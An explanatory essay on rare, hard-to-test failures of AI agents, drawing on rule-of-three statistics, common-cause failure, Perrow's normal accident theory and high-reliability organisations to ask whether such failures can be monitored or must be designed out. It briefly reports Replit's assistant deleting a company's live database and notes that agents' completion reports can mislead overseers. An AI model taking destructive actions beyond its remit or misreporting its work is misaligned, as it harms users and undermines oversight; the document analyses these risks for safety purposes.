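# Rare failures of capable AI agents: whether they can be monitored or must be designed out

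## What a rare failure is and why averages hide it

A rare failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a harmful outcome so infrequent that ordinary testing is likely to miss it. An agent can complete almost all its tasks and still wipe the wrong disk or pay the wrong supplier once in many thousands of tasks. Engineers, surgeons and drug regulators faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and much of the reasoning about it comes from their fields.

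### Definitions

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only returns text. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes systems that independently use outside software, inspect files, run commands and alter documents.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, usually a trained neural network. In an agent built on a language model, the network takes in the instructions and what the agent has read and done so far, and returns probabilities for what comes next. The agent usually picks at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same task can go differently.

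Average-case performance is how well a policy does over typical situations, and worst-case performance is how badly it does in the situation it handles worst. The two can differ widely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes learning systems that do very well on average but extremely poorly on particular inputs. Its test case was a simulated humanoid that fell only about once in 110,000 episodes.

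Exposure is the number of tasks, hours or actions in which a failure could occur. For AI systems it is large and growing. Safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

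A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent while it works and can raise an alarm or stop it. Developers have begun to measure this kind of oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the company's ability to oversee agents' actions on its systems and intervene in them.

A developer can design out a failure by changing the policy so that it does not fail, for instance by further training, but this depends on knowing how the policy will behave. The developer can also change the surrounding system so that the policy's failure cannot cause the harm, which depends on knowing what the agent can reach. For example, Replit's assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025. Without write access, it could not have done so, whatever action its policy selected.

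### What an average leaves out

Agents are usually measured by their mean success rate over a set of tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that under this measure, a harmless formatting error and a deleted file count equally as a task not completed. An agent that always fails on certain tasks also gets the same score as one that fails at random equally often, although a user could learn not to give the first agent the tasks it cannot do.

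Even if a benchmark recorded the severity of every failure perfectly, its average score would barely reflect rare failures, because they make up so little of the total. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks. Because the tasks are a random sample, that score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A disastrous failure on one task in 100,000 lowers the true average by 0.001 percentage points, about 1/700 of the standard error.

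Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon". They warn that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. To get the safety score, they multiply the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtract the result from 1. The most serious violation counts four times as much as a minor one. This works for violations that occur in testing, but an agent that does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks would still score 0.99999.

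Giving a disaster its full weight in an average doesn't help if no disaster occurs during the test. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker that judges one at-fault crash to outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, a car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles is worse than no car at all. But a car that crashes at that rate has a 99% chance of finishing a million-mile test without an at-fault crash, and the average of harms and benefits over those miles will then look excellent.

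### The arithmetic of exposure

Let p be the probability that an agent fails on any one task, and suppose for now that failures are independent across tasks. The agent completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of failures is np.

If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each task, 10,000 tests will show no failures about 90% of the time. Over a million tasks, the expected number of failures is about ten, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 20,000.

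| Number of tasks (n) | Chance of seeing no failure when p = 1 in 100,000 | Expected failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with n clean tests (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 | about 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 3 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 10 | about 1 in 330,000 |

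The last column comes from the "rule of three", which gives an upper limit on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures. The limit is the failure rate p at which a clean run of n tests has a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such test series would produce at least one failure, so a tester who sees none can reject those rates with 95% confidence but cannot rule out lower ones.

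Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They pointed out that a complication absent from a finite series can still happen. The rule also has a regulatory role in drug safety, but it gives only an upper limit. If there are no failures in n cases, that limit is three in n, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) notes that when assessors use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that no trial patient suffered, the side effect can look more common than it is.

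For the agent with p = 1 in 100,000, 10,000 clean tests support only the claim that it fails less than about once in 3,300 tasks, which would allow about 300 failures in a million tasks. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean tests. An agent that fails exactly once in 100,000 tasks on average will get through that many tests without a failure only 5% of the time, while an agent ten times safer will do so about 74% of the time. An agent therefore has to be much safer than the standard before testing is likely to show that it meets it.

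A program can pass a short series of tests and still fail on about 1% of inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) generated a program with each of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. All worked from the same specification, a missile-defence decision procedure from a famous 1986 reliability experiment. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed all of 200 random tests. By the rule of three, each could still have been wrong on as many as 1.5% of inputs. They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, the average was 387 failures, and the worst program failed 10,469 times. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

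### Three sources of rarity

A developer cannot tell from p why failures are rare, and the reason affects how to look for them and how to prevent them. Uesato and colleagues separate the starting conditions of a run, which a tester can choose, from the randomness of the agent and its environment during the run, which the tester can neither observe nor control. Each starting condition x has its own probability of failure, and p is the average of those probabilities over all the conditions the agent will encounter. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every input carries that small risk, or that one input in 100,000 causes failure every time.

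When failures come from chance variation between runs, the same input can succeed one time and fail the next. Jones and colleagues measure this by sampling many answers to one query and recording the fraction that show the unwanted behaviour. For many queries, the probability of that behaviour is below 1% but above zero. These include requests for dangerous instructions that the model nearly always refuses. A tester can find such failures by repeating the query, but may see no warning sign in the input itself.

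If a rare input reliably triggers failure, repeating tests that don't include it will not reveal the problem. Most failures of the faulty programs in Ron and colleagues' study were of this kind and came from one geometrical mistake. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Such a program fails every time on inputs where this difference matters and is unaffected by the mistake on all others. Running the original 200 tests a thousand times would have revealed nothing new. For the same reason, repeating 10,000 tests thirty times does not provide the 300,000 tests required by the rule of three, because each must be a fresh draw from the situations the agent will actually meet.

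The remaining source is a rare combination of ordinary events. Rabanser and colleagues list everyday disturbances that agents must handle, such as a service that times out, a database that returns its fields in a different order, or a user who phrases a request differently. Suppose each of these three occurs independently in 1% of tasks, and an agent handles any one or two of them but does something destructive when all three coincide. In 10,000 tests, each disturbance will occur about 100 times, and the tester will reasonably conclude that the agent copes. All three will coincide only once in a million tasks. Rabanser and colleagues test each type of disturbance in a separate set of runs, which is a sensible way to locate a weakness but cannot reveal a failure that requires a combination. The one-in-a-million estimate is also optimistic, because disturbances often share a cause. A single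 network fault may cause both a timeout and a garbled reply, which makes the combination much more frequent.

### When copies fail together

The exposure formula also works when some tasks are more likely to fail than others. If task i has failure probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They also track the largest single pᵢ, because a few queries often contribute most of the total. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is harder to defend and doesn't hold when many agents are copies of one model.

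If 1,000 copies each perform one task a day with p = 1 in 100,000 and fail independently, a single failure occurs about every 100 days. If the failure instead has a trigger, such as a particular software update, that reaches every copy on the same day, all 1,000 copies fail at once, on average about once every 274 years. Each copy still fails on one day in 100,000, and the average is still one failure per 100 days. Days with any failure are rarer, but each event is 1,000 times larger, which changes the chance that anyone can contain the damage.

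Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a stricter definition for its records. Its *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) counts an event if two or more components fail or prove defective, close enough together in time that the system might not perform its task. The failures must also have a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, and lie within the components' defined boundaries. The coupling mechanism is whatever makes the components susceptible to the same cause. Examples in the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) include one defective design in several identical components, a wrong setting in the calibration procedure for several relief valves, and contaminated fuel that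 disables every emergency generator. Copies of one AI policy fit the first example because they all share that policy's flaws.

Shared causes of failure matter most for backups. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million demands. If they always fail for the same reason, both will fail together once in 1,000, and the second safeguard adds nothing. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may fail for the same reasons as the agent. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), multi-agent systems normally use one base model throughout, because using different models costs more and is less convenient than standardizing on one.

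Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus one third for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. Exam questions are very different from disasters, but the finding counts against treating the number of suppliers as a measure of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point directly.

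Ron and colleagues found that two or more of 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. When they grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. No trio failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program had failed 10,469 times. Voting removed errors unique to one program but not those that programs shared. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, their majority would be wrong about once in two million inputs.

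Shared weaknesses do have the advantage that finding one in a single component shows where to look in the others. The NRC reports that most common-cause events in its records were discovered during inspections, when staff found a defect in one component and then checked the matching one. Likewise, a developer who finds a trigger in one copy of a policy has found it in all of them, which helps if the trigger is found before it occurs in deployment.

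### The question and three answers

Some failures are too rare for testing to reveal and may affect many agents at once. A monitor might catch them as they begin, or developers might have to design them out, in the policy or in the system around it. Researchers who study industrial accidents have debated a similar choice for decades. Proponents of normal accident theory hold that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in unforeseen ways and leave no slack for recovery. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that vigilant, well-trained organisations can run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Engineers in the system safety tradition hold that designers must remove or control hazards, since a system can do harm even when every part works as intended.

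## The view that some accidents cannot be prevented

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic of the three answers in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). Engineers usually try to make a dangerous system safe by adding warnings and safeguards. Perrow argued that this must eventually fail in some systems, because they are too complex for anyone to foresee how their faults will combine. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare. He compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

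### How small failures combine

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, which restates the theory, begins from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes, so designers add backups and alarms, which contain most single failures. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The safeguards do not cover the combination, and the damage spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow calls this a system accident. In a component failure accident, the failures follow a sequence that the designers could anticipate, and better maintenance or management could have prevented the accident. Perrow considers component failure accidents far more common, even in dangerous industries.

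A system accident requires both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Typical signs are parts that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that measure the important quantity only indirectly. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a faulty heat exchanger disturbs both, and operators face two sets of symptoms at once. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

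A tightly coupled system has no slack. Operators cannot delay or reorder its steps, and they have no substitutes except those the designers provided. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so if it fails, people understand what is happening but cannot stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision.

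The argument that some accidents are inevitable rests partly on how many ways failures can combine. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position for no good reason. Among 1,500 valves there are about 1.1 million pairs and 560 million groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but no one can examine them all or train operators to recognise each. Perrow reports in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the nuclear industry's training covered accidents with one major cause and did not simulate multiple failures.

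### Three Mile Island

The plant had two cooling loops. Water in the primary loop carried heat away from the reactor core under high pressure. It passed the heat to a secondary loop, whose steam drove the turbine. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, lists the four failures that occurred on 28 March 1979:

1. Two pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. The turbine shut down, and heat began to build up in the reactor.
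2. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in their pipes closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this. The operators found the problem eight minutes later.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, although its fuel went on producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the primary loop, as intended, and then stuck open.
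4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

All this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total.

No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam absorbs pressure shocks. Because that level was rising, they concluded the system had too much water. Fearing that the tank would fill and leave the pipes exposed to shocks, they followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, more than 800 gallons a minute were then leaving the primary loop and only 50 were entering it. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer,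 who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw what was wrong, with preventing the rest from melting.

The operators had plenty of information but could not tell which of it mattered. So many alarms sounded that they had to switch some off. They attributed a brief pressure spike to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. They also had to decide how much water to inject before they could know what kind of leak they had. Piccard's psychological explanation is that people form a tentative picture of a problem, forget that it was tentative, and then find later evidence against it merely mysterious. Perrow, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

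There had been warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island, which suggests it could have been prevented. The same type of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the water while such a valve was stuck open, but the reactor was running at 9% of capacity and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, then urged the company to alert its other customers. His memo circulated but led to no action until after Three Mile Island. Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year, and Babcock & Wilcox's own experts disagreed about what operators should do. The instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the industry largely reversed them.

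This answer is persuasive about the memo but much less so about the light. An engineer could have seen that the light should show the valve's position, not the command sent to it, without foreseeing the whole accident. If the operators had known the valve was open, they could have closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow's stronger claim is that fixing this light would still leave countless other combinations of failures, one of which would eventually cause an accident at some plant.

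### Who should be in control

Perrow also argues that a system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex needs central control and local discretion at once, and that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide both. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and an action in one place has immediate effects elsewhere, so someone with a view of the whole must decide, or must fix the procedures in advance. In an interactively complex system, only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. Researchers of high-reliability organisations reply that the centre can set the premises for decisions and leave the decisions themselves to the front line, as Haavik (2021) summarises in *Debates and politics in safety science*.

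If management cannot make such systems safe, society has to decide which of them to keep. Perrow compares technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by the cost of replacing them:

| What Perrow recommends | When it applies | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential for catastrophe, or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
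| Tolerate and improve | Low potential for catastrophe, or very costly alternatives | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road traffic |

In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow adds the option of completely redesigning the most dangerous systems to make them more linear and more loosely coupled. This concession means that accidents are inevitable only for a given design, which leaves room for designing them out.

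### Why safeguards can make matters worse

Perrow claims that safeguards can themselves cause accidents, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a dangerous system. A safeguard is one more part that can fail or interact with the others. In 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A safety committee had insisted on adding the piece as a precaution, and it did not appear on the blueprints.

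Backups can also fail from the same cause as the parts they back up, which is known as common-cause failure. The booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger had two O-rings, one behind the other, to seal in hot gas. As Haavik notes, the performance of both depended on the weather, and both failed during a cold launch in 1986. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), add that the second ring contributed to the decision to launch, because managers believed the shuttle would survive even if the first ring failed. If a backup cuts risk tenfold under given conditions but leads people to accept conditions twenty times as dangerous, the overall risk doubles.

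The Challenger disaster is good evidence that redundancy can mislead people, but not that accidents are inevitable. Perrow does not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as true system accidents, because he writes that people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). An accidental nuclear war has never happened, so Sagan studied accidents and near misses. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) draws on this work to describe how the military had linked its early-warning systems, airborne bombers and command posts so closely that a small technical fault or operator error could grow into a major false alarm. Sagan found that the organisations involved often failed to learn from such events, partly because each protected its own interests.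 He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better than high-reliability theory did. He later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could be evidence of either luck or effective defences. Suppose investigators find 30 occasions on which only the last safeguard prevented a disaster, and none on which it failed. By the rule of three, if the occasions were independent, the safeguard's chance of failing on any one of them could be anywhere from close to zero to about 10%. Near misses show how often a system comes to depend on its last safeguard, but they give little information about how strong that safeguard is until there have been a great many of them.

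### Applying the theory to AI

Maas argues that many AI systems may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Their algorithms are opaque, so operators struggle to locate a fault. Many are connected to networks or compete with rivals, and they act faster than a person can intervene. Their developers have goals besides safety, and competition pushes them to deploy early. Maas concludes that such accidents cannot be designed out without giving up many of the technology's benefits.

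Opacity does not by itself make a system interactively complex. Perrow's concept concerns interactions among a system's parts, and an agent whose policy nobody understands has few of these if it can only edit copies of files in one folder. If the same agent has a mailbox, a payment account and a live database, a mistake in one can spread to the others. The owner chooses these connections, even though the opacity comes with the trained network.

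The same is true of speed. A computer acts quickly by nature, but what matters for safety is the time between an agent's action and an effect that nobody can undo. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turn this into a method. For each thing an AI system controls, they rate coupling and complexity on scales from 1 to 5. They then estimate whether people could intervene in time, which depends on:

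- how long an output takes to have its effect
- how much of the system's state people can observe
- how often and how closely anyone looks
- whether an operator who notices a problem can correct it

Two agents can run on the same policy and still leave people different amounts of time to correct errors. If an agent prepares payments for a clerk to release the next morning, people have hours, but if it sends the payments itself, they have seconds. Maas accepts that there is sometimes time to spot errors, giving the example of algorithms that advise on prison sentences, where human institutions move slowly.

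The table applies Perrow's signs of complexity and tight coupling to AI agents.

| Sign | How it can appear in an AI agent system | By nature or by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Limited understanding | Nobody can predict everything a trained network will do | Mostly by nature, with present training methods |
| Indirect information | Staff rely on the agent's own report that it has finished | By choice, since a separate check can inspect the files or accounts |
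| Common-mode connections | Many agents, and perhaps their monitor, run on one model | Partly by choice, since models from other companies share many errors |
| Interconnected subsystems | One agent can change both the test system and the live one | By choice |
| No room for delay | Actions take effect within seconds | By choice in most office work, much less so in fast trading or cyber defence |
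| Few substitutes | There is no backup copy, or no employee who can still do the job | By choice, although people lose skills as they come to rely on automation |

An agent's report that it has finished a task can mislead the way the light at Three Mile Island did, because the agent may have issued a command that did not have the intended effect.

The argument about safeguards applies to AI, but to some safeguards more than others. Maas warns that automatic fail-safes and tripwires, which halt a system when it crosses some limit, add parts that can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways. For example, a monitor that stops an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data split between two places. Maas also argues that operators can come to approve a machine's requests out of habit, which weakens human approval as a safeguard, and cites cases from the 2003 Iraq war in which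 US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Taking away an agent's permission to delete files, however, adds no new part and removes a way for failures to spread.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, regard AI systems as already highly complex and expect them to become tightly coupled as different algorithms begin to interact directly. They think a normal accident is only a matter of time. Developers do now build systems in which several agents pass work to one another, but direct interaction does not have to mean tight coupling. If one agent leaves its work in a queue and another collects it an hour later, a person or program has an hour to check it. Many computers failed to handle the date change in 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow himself concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

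### The main objection and what survives it

Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's classification of industries does not match their safety records. He places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial flying was very safe. Mining, which he ranks low on both complexity and coupling, has always been dangerous. They also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow ranks low, but this example is weak because he lists chemical plants separately, among the high-risk systems.

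Perrow could answer that the theory concerns only system accidents, and that miners die mostly in component failure accidents. This would reconcile the theory with the accident statistics. But Leveson and colleagues observe that, on Perrow's definitions, the two kinds of accident differ only in whether anyone could have anticipated the sequence of failures. Investigators can easily disagree about that afterwards, which makes system accidents hard to count and the theory therefore hard to test.

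A deeper problem is that Perrow rates whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. American nuclear plants resembled one another largely because the country had settled on one basic design. Spacecraft, which Perrow considers tightly coupled, often have conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have "inferred" an industry's coupling and complexity "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". If so, the finding that complex, tightly coupled industries have more system accidents is partly circular. He thought the remedy was to collect data with more rigorous definitions. He later cited a study by Wolf and Berniker (1999) that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported the theory. Studies like this are a better answer to the objection than more examples of disasters, because they compare designs within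 one industry.

Calling an accident inevitable also tells us little without a time scale. Any system with a constant chance of an accident will have one if it runs for long enough, but a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year has only a 0.4% chance over 40 years. Williams and Yampolskiy report this objection from Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the expected wait is far longer than the system's life. This is less reassuring for AI agents, whose exposure can grow very quickly.

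Harm can sometimes be prevented even when its cause can't be foreseen. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Likewise, a company can keep a separate copy of its database without knowing why an agent might delete the original.

These critics accept that complexity and tight coupling make a design more dangerous and that redundancy is a limited remedy, but they reject the conclusion that a whole industry is bound to have accidents. They also disagree with researchers who cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as proof that vigilance can overcome complexity and tight coupling. The critics argue that those operations are loosely coupled, so their safety supports Perrow's theory.

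## The view that vigilant organisations can prevent them

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, arranged for the team to do fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers. Perrow had asked why complex systems fail, but the Berkeley group wanted to know why some hardly ever do. They concluded that people can catch small errors before they grow into accidents.

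### Fieldwork on carriers and in air traffic control

The project also covered US air traffic control and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the team relied on intensive case studies because interviews and questionnaires are of little use to researchers who do not yet know what to ask. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* how they followed two aircraft carriers under four captains, through training and across the Pacific.

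An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live weapons, with a crew of mostly very young sailors. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months, and half the officers leave each year. During flight operations, even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck had a duty to halt flights without asking a superior if they saw a danger. The researchers had expected a strict chain of command. The Navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and it often publicly congratulated those who were right.

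The best-documented example concerns the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Four engines brake the cables, and crews set each engine by hand for the aircraft's speed and weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Teams in separate compartments set the engines, and as many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship listen as others read the settings aloud. The researchers noticed that experienced listeners ignore most of the talk but react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine.

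By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise. These required about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Veterans recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimate that about one setting in a million is wrong, goes uncorrected and has serious consequences.

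Nobody can tell from this record how much the listeners contributed, because the Navy did not document mistakes that someone corrected in time. If crews make one mistake in 1,000 settings and listeners miss one mistake in 1,000, one setting in a million stays wrong. Crews who made only one mistake in a million settings would achieve the same rate with nobody listening.

Air traffic control was calmer than carrier operations, with controllers who trained for a long time, stayed in their jobs and kept aircraft five miles apart under fixed rules. Carrier crews changed constantly, yet the researchers thought this turnover helped keep the ships safe. A typical officer was learning one job, training juniors in it and preparing for the next all at once, so people kept re-examining routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training, the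 crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise, and the observers judged that the risks were visibly higher. They did not measure the increase, but they were comparing the ship with its own usual practice, and most of the evidence for the theory lacks such a comparison.

*Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization* (Roberts, 1990) discusses how aircraft carriers reduce the effects of the components of risk that Perrow had identified. Later researchers turned such observations into general principles.

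### The five hallmarks

The best-known list comes from the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007). They explain it using the example of a failed controlled burn. In May 2000 a National Park Service crew set out to burn 300 acres at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, to clear dead wood that could feed a larger fire. The fire escaped, spread over 48,000 acres, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

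Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. Staff report mistakes and near misses, and the organisation studies them. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, adds that these organisations even take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. In the two weeks before the Cerro Grande burn, four planned burns had escaped in the surrounding area. On the night of the burn, the crew burned a strip along the boundary as a firebreak and then could not put out its inner edge. They let it burn, which meant they could no longer call off the larger fire.

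An organisation that is reluctant to simplify distrusts the first explanation of an event, especially a familiar one. It rotates people between jobs, hires people with unusual training and holds adversarial reviews, in which colleagues try to find fault with a plan. The official in charge at Cerro Grande had rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 instead of the correct 1, 3 and 5. Someone had posted the wrong scale online, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. On the correct scale, the same judgements would have put the burn above the level he was qualified to lead and called for more people.

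Sensitivity to operations means that somebody always knows what is happening where the work is done, as the listeners on a carrier do. At Cerro Grande the official asked for a fresh crew at 3 a.m. on Friday, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor. At 7.30 the dispatch office still refused to release a crew until he declared that the fire had escaped, although he wanted the crew to prevent an escape. The crew arrived at 11 a.m., and the fire escaped two hours later.

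Commitment to resilience is the ability to keep errors small and recover from them. Carriers normally run some units below capacity so they can take over if another unit fails, and many officers can do several jobs besides their own. Only six people stayed to hold the Cerro Grande fire after midnight, and they had worked for nearly thirty hours by the time help came.

Deference to expertise means decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Carrier crews follow the hierarchy in routine work and depart from it when events move quickly. The dispatcher instead deferred to an absent supervisor over the person watching the fire. Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish expertise from long service, since people can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. They also suspect that some of the fire crew relied too much on a famous firefighter who had joined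 them, and stopped trusting what they saw themselves.

### Why this is a theory of monitoring

Weick and Sutcliffe say that the first three hallmarks help an organisation anticipate trouble and the last two help it contain trouble. Early signs of trouble are usually faint, and most people respond weakly to them. *Managing the Unexpected* recommends a strong response, because problems are easiest to correct at this stage.

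Vigilance offers a way round Perrow's difficulty that nobody can examine every combination of faults. Suppose an accident requires three independent faults at once. If watchful staff halve the time that each fault lasts, the three will coincide one eighth as often. Staff can therefore make such accidents rarer by finding and repairing individual faults quickly, without knowing which combinations are dangerous.

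The calculation holds only if people can see each fault separately and have time to repair it. It does not apply to an agent that works perfectly until a rare input makes it delete a database in one step, because there is no earlier fault to find. A monitor would have to recognise the harmful action and block it before it took effect.

Strong responses to weak signals also produce many false alarms. Dietterich cites police in South Wales who used face recognition at 15 public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Officers at a public event can check each alert before they act. Dietterich contrasts this with a proposal to put face recognition in American police body cameras, where an officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alert.

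### What the theory asks of AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must form a high-reliability organisation. He says an organisation that cannot achieve this, as in the example of the police cameras, should not use the AI. After the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on ships with the same automated defence system, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), which Dietterich cites.

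The AI would have to help with the monitoring. Dietterich wants it to check its own behaviour, the human team and its surroundings for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. It should have a model of its own competence and each person's, so that it can pass a problem to the right human. People should be able to understand its structure and predict its behaviour. It should also be able to revise its plans with them as events unfold, which a fixed policy cannot do.

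Dietterich goes further and suggests that the AI should watch for overconfidence, complacency or reduced attention in the team, and be able to halt operations when it detects them, as every sailor on a flight deck can. The proposal is a short note that argues by analogy and reports no experiments, and the analogy is weakest where the AI has to monitor itself. The sailor who notices a wrong setting is not the one who made it, whereas an agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its own work.

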